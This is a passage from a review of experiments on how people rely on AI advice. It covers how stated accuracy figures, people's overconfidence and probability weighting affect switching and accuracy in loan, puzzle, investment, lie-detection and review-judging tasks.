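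People's first answers can explain most of this apparent preference for bad advice. If people are wrong on 57% of cases when working alone, as in the pilot, their first answers will match about 57% of the AI's wrong advice and only 43% of its right advice. If they then switch to the AI's answer in about 42% of disagreements, whether the advice is right or wrong, they will end up following about 75% of the wrong advice and 67% of the right advice. Their final accuracy will be 54%, close to the actual average of 52%. Participants therefore showed little sign that they could tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

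### Whether people understood the figure

He et al. published a table of average reliance by numeracy level across all three groups. It compares the quarter of participants with the highest numeracy ratings, the middle half and the lowest quarter.

| Measure | High numeracy | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 69% | 69% | 71% |
| Switch fraction | 39% | 44% | 41% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
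| Relative self-reliance | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Final accuracy | 50% | 52% | 55% |

None of these differences was significant, and numeracy was also unrelated to reliance among people who saw an analogy. The result counts against the idea that poor understanding of percentages was the main obstacle. However, participants rated their own numeracy, and people who overrate their ability to judge loans may overrate their numeracy too. Nobody checked whether participants knew what "75% accurate" meant.

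The analogies were meant to improve understanding directly. People who were more familiar with the subject of their analogy felt they understood the AI better, but they didn't rely on it differently. Some analogies may have given people the wrong idea of the AI's accuracy. One participant thought weather forecasts were wrong most of the time, so found it ironic that the researchers had used them to illustrate 75% accuracy.

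The analogy group's lower accuracy is harder to explain. The group scored seven points below the one shown only the figure, a gap of about half a standard deviation. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies drew attention to the risk of the AI being wrong, so people relied on it less. But neither agreement nor switching was significantly lower in the analogy group. People might instead have become worse at choosing when to switch, or the group might have started with less accurate answers by chance. Comparing the groups' first answers would help separate these explanations, but the published averages cover only the final answers.

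In a follow-up study, 248 new participants saw all three analogies, each with four loan applications, of which the AI got three right. They were much less familiar with French trains (1.7 on a six-point scale) than with weather forecasts (5.1) or the vaccine (4.7). Reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly between the analogies. This makes it less likely that an unfamiliar comparison spoiled the first experiment. But nobody in the follow-up saw the figure without an analogy, so the study provides no further evidence on whether analogies help or harm.

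### Overestimation as an explanation

He and colleagues argue that participants probably thought they could do better than 75% themselves. They connect this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do badly at a task overestimate how well they did. They also point out that people in the speed-dating experiments relied on the model more after seeing their own score next to the model's.

Participants in the loan experiments did not estimate their own accuracy, so the explanation that they overestimated themselves rests on earlier research and on the failure of the analogies to help. He and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute all of the under-reliance to overestimation.

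The choice of cases made some overestimation almost inevitable, because people in the pilot did worse than a coin toss, and a person has little reason to expect that. But only people who expected to be right more than 75% of the time had reason to ignore the AI, and most participants did not ignore it.

People may instead have decided case by case, keeping the answers they felt sure about. That can be sensible, but the hard cases in this task probably made people feel sure of wrong answers. People may also give a stated accuracy of 75% less weight than it deserves, even when they have a realistic view of their own accuracy.

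### Overestimation on logic questions

The same group did measure self-assessment in another experiment, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). It gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions and advice from an AI that was right on four questions out of six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, and 101 overestimated. The paper does not mention giving participants an accuracy figure for the AI.

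| First six questions | Estimate too low | Estimate correct | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer much less often than the others. From this, He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's performance leads to under-reliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence for this conclusion.

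The causation could run the other way, because rejecting good advice lowers people's scores and so makes them more likely to have overestimated themselves. Suppose two people each expect to get four questions right. One follows the AI's good advice and gets four, while the other rejects it and gets two. The second person counts as having overestimated, though both had the same opinion of themselves.

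Two details in the table fit this reading better than a simple effect of self-confidence. People who underestimated their score switched about as often as those who estimated it correctly, whereas they should have switched most if low self-confidence increased reliance. Overconfident people had the lowest relative self-reliance of the three groups, whereas they should have kept more of their right answers when the AI was wrong if overconfidence made people stick to their own answers.

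Another problem is that participants estimated their scores after seeing the AI's advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) randomly assigned 300 people to plan events with or without advice from a generative AI. The advice increased people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. An estimate made after advice may therefore partly reflect the advice.

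A better test is to change people's opinion of themselves and see whether their reliance changes. In the logic experiment, He and colleagues gave about half of the participants a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates of their score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The 50 who had overestimated switched slightly more often afterwards (up from 31% to 36%), and their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but neither change was significant. Accuracy among the 37 who had underestimated fell from 73% to 55%.

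The researchers suggest that the tutorial made people who had underestimated themselves too sure of their ability, or put them off the AI by showing its mistakes. Luck could also explain much of this pattern. People who underestimate their score on six questions will often have had a lucky run, and those who overestimate it will often have had an unlucky one, so both groups' scores should move towards the average on the next six. The randomised comparison of everyone with and without the tutorial avoids this problem, and in that comparison the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

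### Separating self-assessment from the outcome

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reduced the circularity by measuring self-assessment and the benefit of AI on different cases. The data came from 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI. For each patient, Martin calculated the gap between the radiologist's average confidence and accuracy from their unaided judgments of all the other patients.

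AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence gap was one standard deviation smaller gained about 0.49 percentage points more from AI (*p* = 0.026). Martin also describes an experiment by Caplin and colleagues in which people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. The experiment measured confidence and benefit on separate sets of photographs and found the same relationship.

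These results suggest that people who know how accurate they are benefit more from an AI, but the results don't isolate the effect of overconfidence, because the gap also includes underconfidence. When Martin used a measure that separated the two, more overconfident radiologists seemed to gain less, but the association was not significant (*p* = 0.121). Radiologists who judge their own accuracy well may also differ from others in ways the data do not record.

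### Confidence before the advice

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested stated accuracy together with people's confidence in their own answers. The 121 participants each read short company reports and predicted whether 20 share prices would rise or fall. They answered on a slider from −100 (certain fall) to 100 (certain rise), so the distance from zero showed how confident they were. They then saw an AI's prediction with a stated accuracy of 51% or 80%, chosen at random each time, and could move the slider.

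The table gives the switch fractions.

| Confidence in first answer | AI "51% accurate" | AI "80% accurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| At or below the median | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| All | 26.9% | 36.3% |

The higher figure increased switching overall, unlike the 75% figure in the loan task. Each participant here saw both the 80% figure and one barely above 50%, which probably made the difference more noticeable.

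People's confidence in their own answers affected how often they switched more than the AI's stated accuracy did. They switched less often when they were confident and the AI was described as 80% accurate than when they were unsure and it was described as 51% accurate. They recorded their confidence on each question before seeing the advice for it, so that advice could not have influenced their confidence. The stated accuracy had a significant effect only when people were confident, but this doesn't establish that the effect was larger than when they were unsure.

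The slider somewhat exaggerates the role of confidence. Someone who moves from 80 to 10 after the AI predicts a fall has used the advice heavily, but counts as having rejected it because the answer is still above zero. An unsure person who starts at 5 needs only a small move to count as having switched.

Confidence also wasn't randomly assigned, and being confident is not the same as overestimating oneself. In this experiment, confident people accepted less of the AI's correct advice (27.9% against 41.2%), but also less of its wrong advice (20.9% against 43.2%). Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that adjusting people's confidence could improve performance by nearly 50%. That figure is the relative increase in accepting correct advice, from 27.9% to 41.2%, not a gain in accuracy. Achieving it without also increasing acceptance of wrong advice would require identifying in advance when the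 AI was right.

When people decide whether to ask an AI for advice, their confidence in themselves can matter about as much as their confidence in the AI. In another experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, 200 people planned four events each and could ask a generative AI for help, which they did for 81% of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI was associated with about five times the odds of asking, and the same increase in self-confidence with about one-fifth the odds. More self-confident people also copied less of the advice they received. The researchers gave no accuracy figure, and planning a dinner party has no single right answer, so this experiment cannot show whether the confident people were overestimating themselves.

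### An AI "about 76% accurate"

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 27 master's students that an AI had been about 76% accurate in the past, then gave them visual puzzles with eight possible answers. The students were right 37.0% of the time before seeing the AI's answer and 49.8% after, which seems to show clear underuse of the AI given its stated accuracy. An explanation of the AI's answer then made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%).

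If the AI had been right on 76% of these puzzles, students could have gained another 26 percentage points by always following it. But 76% was a rough average for two models. One had scored 87.9% on a large set of test puzzles, and the other had solved ten of 16. Cohen and colleagues also chose fairly hard puzzles, and ended each half of the experiment once a student had disagreed with the AI four times.

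Their appendix analyses 206 puzzles on which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. The reported percentages imply that the AI was right on 108 of these (52%). Students were right on 103 (50%) after seeing the AI's answer. That 50% is so close to the 49.8% in the main results that both figures probably describe the same puzzles. If so, always following the AI would have gained the students only about two more percentage points.

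The students still handled much of the advice badly. They switched to the right answer on 70 of the 108 puzzles where the AI was right, but they also seem to have given up about 43 right answers where it was wrong. Under-reliance and over-reliance largely cancelled out, so they scored almost the same as if they had followed every recommendation.

Every student read the same 76% figure, so the experiment cannot show what difference the figure made. Students also rated their confidence in their own answer before seeing the AI's. When the two answers differed, students adopted the AI's 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The AI was right in only about half of these disagreements, so students may have been justified in keeping some of their own answers.

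## Investment choices: how people weigh a stated percentage

Someone who reads that an AI is 90% accurate may understand the figure and still act as if it were lower. Psychologists and economists have long found that people choose between gambles as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low ones higher. Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) applied this finding to the stated accuracy of an AI, using hypothetical investment choices. If people discount accuracy figures in the same way, that might help explain why participants in the speed-dating and loan experiments followed the AI less than they should have.

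### Probabilities and decision weights

The idea comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The average payout of a gamble is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability. In prospect theory, people choose as if they multiplied by a decision weight instead of the probability. The probability weighting function gives the decision weight for each probability.

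Two of the original problems show why the theory needs weights. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the certain amount. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% took the chance of 4,000. The second problem is the first with both chances divided by four, so anyone who weighs the amounts by their stated probabilities should choose the same way in both. Many people did not, because the step from 100% to 80% mattered more to them than the step from 25% to 20%.

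*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results held for 94% of the items, though some effects were weaker than in 1979.

### Experiment 1: gambles on an AI's advice

Kamada and colleagues adapted items from that replication. They gave 91 people 24 choices between gambles and described the gambles as following an AI with a given accuracy. For example, an 80% chance of winning can be described as following an AI that is right 80% of the time.

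The pattern is very common with ordinary gambles, so finding it here would mean that people treat an accuracy figure much like any other odds, not that they are especially wary of AI.

The experiment also compared telling people how often the AI is correct with telling them how often it is incorrect. "Correct 90% of the time" and "incorrect 10% of the time" contain the same information, so a sensible person should make the same choice after reading either. The speed-dating instructions stated only how often the AI was correct, so their results might not hold for the other wording.

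Prospect theory suggests that stating an AI's chance of error, rather than its chance of success, could have two opposing effects. The first comes from how people weigh probabilities. They may give too much weight to a 10% chance of error, but they may also give too little weight to "90% correct", and the second bias could hurt the AI more. With the weights that Kamada and colleagues estimated in their second experiment, a 90% chance of success counts as 0.81, while a 10% chance of error counts as 0.16, which leaves 0.84 for success. If people weigh only the number they are shown, the error wording should therefore make the AI look slightly better. The second effect is that mentioning errors may make people think about what they could lose. In prospect theory, losses count for more than gains of the same size, so this could outweigh the first effect.

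The loss an error causes can affect whether people use computer assistance, separately from how often errors happen. Quinn and Cockburn let people choose between selecting text with and without a feature that extends the selection to whole words. In one experiment, people who wanted to override the feature had to backtrack, undoing part of their selection. In the other, they pressed a key and waited, which took about as long overall but lost no progress. The results fitted a model in which people dislike losing progress more than the lost time would justify. An accuracy figure in either wording doesn't account for lost progress.

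### Experiment 2: what following the AI is worth

Choices between gambles show that people distort probabilities, but only roughly how much. To estimate this more closely, Kamada and colleagues asked 20 students for 165 certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a person finds as attractive as a gamble. For example, suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and following it pays £100 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. This gamble pays £90 on average. If the least a person would accept instead is a guaranteed £81, their certainty equivalent is £81.

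That answer alone does not prove that the person underweights 90%, because people also tend to value each extra pound less than the one before. If the value of money to someone grew with its square root, they would accept £81 for this gamble even if they weighed 90% correctly, since 0.9 × √100 = 9 = √81.

Low probabilities help separate the two explanations. When the AI is right only 10% of the time, the person with the square-root values would accept £1, while someone who values money evenly but gives 10% a weight of 0.16 would want £16. Researchers therefore ask for certainty equivalents at many different amounts and probabilities, and look for the curve that fits them best.

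Kamada and colleagues used a standard formula for the weight *W* of a probability *p*:

*W*(*p*) = *p*^*g* / [*p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*]^(1/*g*).

If *g* is 1, the weight equals the probability. As *g* falls below 1, the weights of high probabilities drop further below the true figures. The students' answers gave a *g* of 0.751. For a stated accuracy of 90%, 0.9^0.751 is 0.924 and 0.1^0.751 is 0.177. They add up to 1.101, and raising this to the power 1/0.751 gives 1.137. The weight is therefore 0.924 / 1.137, or about 0.81.

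The same calculation gives a weight of about 0.54 for 60% and 0.16 for 10%. Above about 40%, the weight is lower than the true probability, so these students would have undervalued nearly any AI worth using on a two-option question. However, the estimate comes from only 20 students, and asking each person more questions cannot show how much the curve differs in other groups.

The curve also keeps most of the difference between a good AI and a poor one, since going from 60% to 90% accuracy raises the weight by 27 percentage points. A curve this mild would not explain why the higher accuracy figures in the speed-dating experiment added only about one switch in 20 predictions.

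### Whether a figure is better than none

Kamada and colleagues claim that giving people an accuracy figure reduces misperception. For the case without a figure, they use a *g* of 0.35 from *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022). The *g* of 0.751 with a stated figure is much closer to 1, so the figure seems to have removed much of the distortion.

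This comparison cannot support the claim. Cockburn and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study of assistive interfaces, which offer suggestions or adjust what the user enters. They measured how much people overused poor assistance and underused good assistance. Their value of *g* comes from different people doing a different task, and using an interface feature takes effort and can interrupt the work. Any of these differences could have lowered *g*, whether or not people had read an accuracy figure.

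The lower value is unusual compared with the *g* of 0.71 for ordinary gambles among people in the United States, which Nizri and colleagues take from an international survey by Rieger and colleagues. The table gives the weights for all three values, assuming 0.35 belongs to the same formula.

| Stated accuracy | Investment choices (*g* = 0.751) | US survey (*g* = 0.71) | Interface assistance (*g* = 0.35) |
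|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 75% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The investment weights are close to those from the survey, which was not about AI. The interface weights are far lower, and 90% accurate help counts for only about twice as much as 10% accurate help. People probably see a bigger difference between the two than that, so the value of 0.35 probably also reflects habit, effort or annoyance with the interface.

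The formula can't give a weight without a probability to start from, and someone who has neither read a figure nor seen any results doesn't have one. They have to guess the accuracy, and their guess may be wrong even if they weigh it perfectly. If they learn the accuracy by watching results instead, research on gambles suggests that the distortion may be reversed, because people who learn odds only from experience tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are.

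A fair test would give similar people the same investment choices and tell only some of them how accurate the AI is. The rest could watch the AI's results or get no information, and everyone would estimate its accuracy. Researchers could then see whether the stated accuracy corrected people's beliefs, changed how they acted on those beliefs, or both.

### From investments to advice

In an investment, the alternative to following the AI's advice is often to keep a safe amount of money, so underweighting the stated percentage can change the decision. Suppose a person can keep £85 or follow the advice for a 90% chance of £100. The gamble is worth £90 on average but feels like £81, so they keep the certain £85 and reject the advice, even though the AI is accurate.

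Decisions about whether to look at a suggestion can work similarly. Suppose that checking a suggested word takes one second and saves 1.2 seconds whenever the word is right. Checking then saves time on average only if the suggestions are right more than 83% of the time. A person who gives 90% a weight of 0.81 will stop checking and lose a little time.

In *Cognitive Biases and Perceptual Distortions in Human-Computer Interaction*, Suwanaposee (2024) tested this kind of decision with five text-suggestion systems, each with a different chance of showing the word a person needed. People looked at suggestions too often when the system was inaccurate and too rarely when it was accurate, as the weighting function predicts. This is better evidence about reliance than hypothetical gambles, because the participants were using the suggestions to type.

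In most of the experiments on AI advice, people face a different choice. They can use the AI's answer or their own, which may also be wrong, and the reward for being right is the same either way. The investors had no answer of their own to weigh against the AI's.

Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, because the AI is more accurate. They should still follow it if they treat its accuracy as 81%. If they distort their own accuracy in the same way, they treat it as 54%, and the AI's is still higher. The curve *g* that Kamada and colleagues found always gives a higher probability a higher weight, so applying it to both accuracies never changes which one is higher.

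Weighting can change this decision only if people discount the AI's accuracy more than their own. They might, because the AI's accuracy is given as a percentage, while people usually judge their own from a feeling. If they discount only the AI's figure, people who expect to be right between 81% and 90% of the time will wrongly reject a 90% accurate AI. For the 75% accurate AI in the loan experiment, the range is 66% to 75%. Weighting could therefore add to the effect of overestimating one's own skill, since a smaller overestimate would be enough to make someone reject good advice. It cannot explain why someone who expects to be right 60% of the time would reject a 90% accurate AI.

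Decision weights also differ from beliefs. Someone who accepts £81 for a 90% chance of £100 may be sure that the chance is 90% but dislike the risk of getting nothing. Enke and Graeber offer another reason for the difference in *Cognitive Uncertainty*. They find that people who are unsure which choice is best for them respond only weakly to probabilities, so their decisions move towards the middle. On average, this produces the same overweighting of low chances and underweighting of high ones.

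If uncertainty about the choice is the cause, explaining the percentage again will not help much, but simplifying the decision might. This explanation also fits Suwanaposee's typists, who could have been unsure whether looking at a suggestion was worth the time. It may also fit *Leaving money on the table* (2025), which reports that people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. In that experiment, 127 people did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid.

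Rechkemmer and Yin's dating experiment, which did ask about beliefs, suggests that something other than the investment curve influenced people's responses. Before feedback, in the groups whose model later scored 55%, stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised people's average belief in the model's predictions by only 2.7 percentage points. On the investment curve, the same change would raise the weight by 27 points. Unlike an investor who knows only the AI's accuracy, the dating participants also had a profile to judge and a confidence score for every prediction, which gave them other reasons to believe or doubt each one.

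### Correcting for the curve

If people give high probabilities too little weight, a designer could compensate by showing them a larger number. Nizri and colleagues did this with their rain and loan forecasts, using an approximate inverse of the weighting function with the US parameter value of 0.71. With that value, a 90% forecast would have to be shown as about 97% to get a weight of 0.90.

Thirty people saw each version of the forecasts in the rain task, and 35 did in the loan task. Participants rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan, and learned the outcome after each of 20 cases. Calibrating the forecasts hardly changed how closely the ratings followed them. When the researchers also corrected for the weighting function, the correlation between forecasts and ratings rose significantly in both tasks.

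The rise does not show that the correction worked for the reason Nizri and colleagues give. The correction moves most forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, which spreads them out. Ratings usually correlate more strongly with widely spread numbers than with closely bunched ones, even if people take every number at face value. The correlation was lower in a version with similar numbers but random outcomes. This suggests that people follow forecasts less when the forecasts prove useless, but the wider spread may also have contributed to the rise.

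A higher correlation also does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Someone deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors may reasonably want to know that the chance of rain is 10%, but the corrected forecast would show about 4.5%. This would mislead people who do not distort probabilities. Those who do might learn from the outcomes that the forecasts are too extreme and start to discount them.

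## Lie detection: whether disclosing accuracy improves decisions

Telling people how accurate an AI is can change how often they follow it without improving their decisions. In the loan experiment, telling people that the AI was 75% accurate had no detectable effect on how often they followed it or how well they decided. Two lie-detection experiments found clearer effects. Their AIs ranged from less accurate than random guessing to far more accurate than the people using them.

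### Three contestants, one of them genuine

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show. Three contestants all claim to be the same person, such as an army captain who climbs mountains, and a panel questions them about that person's life. The real person must answer truthfully, but the two impostors may lie. In one transcript, a contestant gave the height of Mount Whitney as 20,000 feet, while the other two said 14,400 and 14,496.

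The researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 pick the real person in each of 132 transcripts. It was right on 56% of them, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers then put together three sets of five transcripts. GPT-4 was right on one transcript in the first set, two in the second and three in the third, so the sets gave them advisors that were 20%, 40% and 60% accurate.

Each of the 545 US participants read one set, picked a contestant in each transcript and rated their confidence in each pick. They then saw the AI's picks next to their own and chose which to submit. About half also saw how many of the five the AI got right, both as a count and as a percentage. At the end, the computer chose one transcript at random, and participants earned $3 if their final pick for it was right.

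The stated accuracy was the AI's exact score on the five transcripts in front of the participant, not a forecast from earlier test data, so the conditions favoured disclosure.

| AI's accuracy | Disclosed? | Accuracy before advice | Picks switched to the AI's | Final accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
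| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.3 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

The switching column gives switches as a share of all picks, including those that already matched the AI's. If people disagreed with the AI on two thirds of the transcripts, as two random guessers would, the share of disagreements on which they switched ranged from about 20% to 37%.

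The 20% accurate AI made people significantly less accurate than they were unaided when its accuracy was not disclosed. With disclosure, they switched less (*p* = 0.002) and their accuracy hardly fell. The 60% accurate AI raised accuracy by about ten points whether or not its accuracy was disclosed. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protects people from a poor advisor and makes little difference with a good one.

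The evidence that disclosure protects people from an inaccurate AI is weaker than it looks, because both groups with the 20% accurate AI ended up at about 25% accuracy. Accuracy fell more in the group without disclosure because that group had started higher. The starting difference was due to chance, since nobody had yet seen the AI's picks or its accuracy. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives disclosure a 4.2-point advantage (*p* = 0.028), but comparing the final accuracies shows no benefit (*p* = 0.88). Adjusting the final accuracies for the starting points gives a benefit of roughly three points (*p* ≈ 0.08). All of these tests treat one person's five picks as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

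People seem to have switched without knowing which picks were right. If they switch at random when they disagree with the AI, their accuracy should change by the fraction of disagreements on which they switch times the gap between the AI's accuracy and their own. With disagreement on two thirds of transcripts, this rule predicts changes of −3.3, −1.1, +0.1, −0.5, +8.4 and +8.2 points, in the order of the table. Chance could explain the differences between these predictions and the actual changes.

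The rule also explains why the 40% accurate AI could do little good or harm. People judged about 41% of its transcripts correctly on their own, so switching at random would barely change their accuracy. Final accuracy was higher with disclosure than without (*p* = 0.049), but much of that difference may be due to chance.

### What people expected of the AI

At the end, participants estimated how many of the AI's five picks were right. Among those who had not seen its score, the average estimate was 2.7 for the AI that got one right, 2.8 for the AI that got two and 2.9 for the AI that got three. They also switched about equally often with all three, so they could not tell a poor advisor from a good one by its answers. Another 181 people made the estimate before they saw any of the AI's picks and could earn $1.50 for a correct one. Their average estimates were between 3.0 and 3.3.

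A stated accuracy of 60% therefore matched what people already believed, while 20% and 40% were lower than they expected. This can explain why disclosure reduced switching only with the two less accurate advisors.

People may not correct such expectations through experience alone. In *Unrealistic optimism in advice taking*, participants watched advisors predict a stock's performance and got repeated feedback, but they still overrated the advisors and bet on their predictions more than the results justified.

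Bhattacharya and colleagues model a person who follows the AI if they think it is more accurate than they are, relying on its stated accuracy if disclosed and on their own expectation otherwise. In this model, disclosure changes a decision only if the person's accuracy lies between the AI's expected and actual accuracy. For example, someone who is right half the time and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time should stop following it on learning that it is 20% accurate. Someone with the same expectation who is right 70% of the time would have ignored the AI even without disclosure.

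The averages do not quite fit this account. Participants who were not told the AI's accuracy were 60% to 66% confident in their own picks and expected the AI to be right 54% to 58% of the time. If each person had been equally confident in every pick, the average participant would never have switched. But confidence varied greatly from pick to pick, and people switched more often when they were unsure.

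If people switched whenever their confidence in a pick was lower than the accuracy they expected from the AI, they would switch on about 21%, 24% and 30% of picks when they did not know the AI's score. This assumes bell-shaped confidence ratings and disagreement on two thirds of transcripts. The actual rates were close, at 22%, 24% and 25%. With disclosure, people following the same rule would switch on 3%, 14% and 33% of picks, but the actual rates were 14%, 17% and 23%. People responded to the stated accuracy in the right direction, but only about a third as strongly as the rule implies.

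People still took the 20% accurate AI's answer on about one pick in seven, although a random guess would have been right more often. With the 60% accurate AI, they could have gained another 14 points by always following it. They were about 60% confident in their own picks but right on only 37%. Being told the AI's accuracy did not reduce this overconfidence.

None of the three advisors was more accurate than people expected, so this experiment cannot show what happens when disclosure is good news.

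### An AI far better than its users

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine ones from TripAdvisor or invented ones written by paid online workers. The AI was much more accurate than people at this task, and was right on 87% of 320 held-out reviews. Each participant judged 20 of these reviews and earned a small bonus for every right answer. Each group had 80 people.

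| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% | – |
| Review and the model's answer | 61.9% | About 65% |
| The same, with a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | About 79% |

The 65% is an estimate from the group's accuracy. The 79% comes from Lai and Tan's finding that people who read the statement agreed with the model about as often as a second group, which agreed 78.7% of the time. The second group saw no accuracy figure, but the words that most influenced the model's answer were highlighted for them. There is no switch fraction because participants saw the model's answer from the start.

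The statement raised people's accuracy by 12.7 points, far more than disclosure did with the game-show transcripts. Most of the gain came from people following the model more often. When the model is right 87% of the time, an extra 14 points of agreement, spread evenly over its right and wrong answers, would add about ten points of accuracy.

The remaining two or three points might come from better choices about when to follow the model. People who read the statement followed the model's right answers significantly more often than its wrong ones, while the difference was not significant among those who saw only its answers. Lai and Tan do not report a direct comparison of the two groups on this point. Still, the statement could plausibly improve these choices if people who think highly of a model overrule it only when they have a strong reason.

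Other groups read false accuracy figures for the same model. Agreement with the model fell slightly as the stated accuracy dropped from 87% to 70%, 60% and 50%. But even people told it was 50% accurate followed it more, and were more accurate themselves, than people who read no figure. Following it more helped them only because the model was actually more accurate than 50%.

When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant being right "5 out of 10 times", participants' agreement with the AI fell by about ten percentage points and their accuracy by about seven. Neither then differed significantly from the results with no figure. Bhattacharya and colleagues also gave their figure as a count, which may be one reason low accuracies reduced reliance in their experiment.

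When Lai and Tan highlighted random words next to the model's answer, agreement rose to 73.4%, although the highlighting contained no useful information. Stating the model's true accuracy, 87%, raised agreement more, but part of that effect may have come from showing people something extra rather than from their understanding the figure.

Even when told the model's true accuracy, participants scored 12 points below the model. Overconfidence seems unlikely to explain this gap for most of them, since across the groups about 42% estimated their own score correctly, 40% underestimated it and only 18% overestimated it.

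### What a single number can achieve

In the earlier example, the person gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right and the AI gets 80 right. They disagree on 44 questions, and the AI is right on 32 of those. The table shows the average result if the person switches to the AI's answers without knowing which 32 are right.

| Switch fraction | Right answers gained | Right answers given up | Final accuracy |
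|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.6 | 3.6 | 66% |
| 60% | 19.2 | 7.2 | 72% |
| 100% | 32 | 12 | 80% |

Suppose the person switches to the AI's answer 30% of the time, then reads that the AI is 80% accurate and begins switching 60% of the time. Their accuracy rises by six points, but they also adopt twice as many wrong answers from the AI. Disclosure would therefore look harmful in a study that measured only over-reliance and helpful in one that measured only accuracy.

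People could reach the same accuracy with far fewer switches if they chose better which answers to change. At a switch fraction of 30%, the person changes about 13 answers. If all 13 new answers were right, accuracy would be 73%, slightly more than with 26 indiscriminate switches. The person can't tell from the stated accuracy which 13 answers to change, but can sometimes tell from confidence scores.

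If the AI were 40% accurate, the same increase in switching would lower accuracy by six points, from 54% to 48%. Disclosure can therefore improve decisions if it moves people towards whichever is more accurate, the AI or their own judgement, even if it doesn't help anyone recognise a wrong answer.

People who can judge how likely each of their own answers is to be right can make better use of the AI's stated accuracy, by keeping an answer only when they think its chance of being right is higher than that figure. The game-show participants were too overconfident for this to work well.

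### More information and no better answers

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, seem to contradict the idea that more reliance on an accurate model improves decisions. They asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. On some questions, participants saw only a model's recommendation. On others, they were also allowed or required to watch four short videos about the model. One video gave the model's accuracy on that type of question, which ranged from 72% to 93%. The others covered its training data, its design and its output for that question.

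People agreed with the model more often when they had to watch the videos than when they saw only its recommendation. Agreement rose by eight percentage points for the crowds and 3.7 for the animals, but only the increase for the crowds was significant. The videos did not make people more accurate when the recommendation was wrong. Among those who watched the accuracy video, agreement was no higher when the stated accuracy was higher.

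The choice of questions explains much of this. Suresh and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong, so a model that had scored 72% to 93% in tests was right on only 50% of the questions participants saw. People working alone were right on 59% of the animals and 72% of the crowds. The model was less accurate than they were, so following it more could only lower accuracy unless people chose well which recommendations to follow. The reported results imply that, with recommendations, people averaged about 56% on the animals and 63% on the crowds.

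The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether an accuracy figure helps when it applies to the user's own cases. It does show that extra information about a model can increase reliance when reliance is a mistake. But participants who were required to watch the videos had to watch all four, so we can't tell how much the accuracy figure contributed to the increase.

It is easier to understand why stated accuracy was not linked to agreement. Every stated figure was at least as high as people's average accuracy without help, so following the model was sensible whichever figure they saw. Agreement was also already high, averaging 84% for the animals and 78% for the crowds across all the questions with recommendations.

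Participants did not follow the recommendations blindly, rejecting 28.7% of the wrong ones and 9.5% of the right ones. They rejected wrong recommendations most often when there was a visible problem, such as a dark photograph or very low probabilities in the model's output. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, these clues were about the particular case. For the animals, participants rejected 28.4% of wrong recommendations when there was such a problem and 15.4% when there wasn't.

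### Expectations without an accuracy figure

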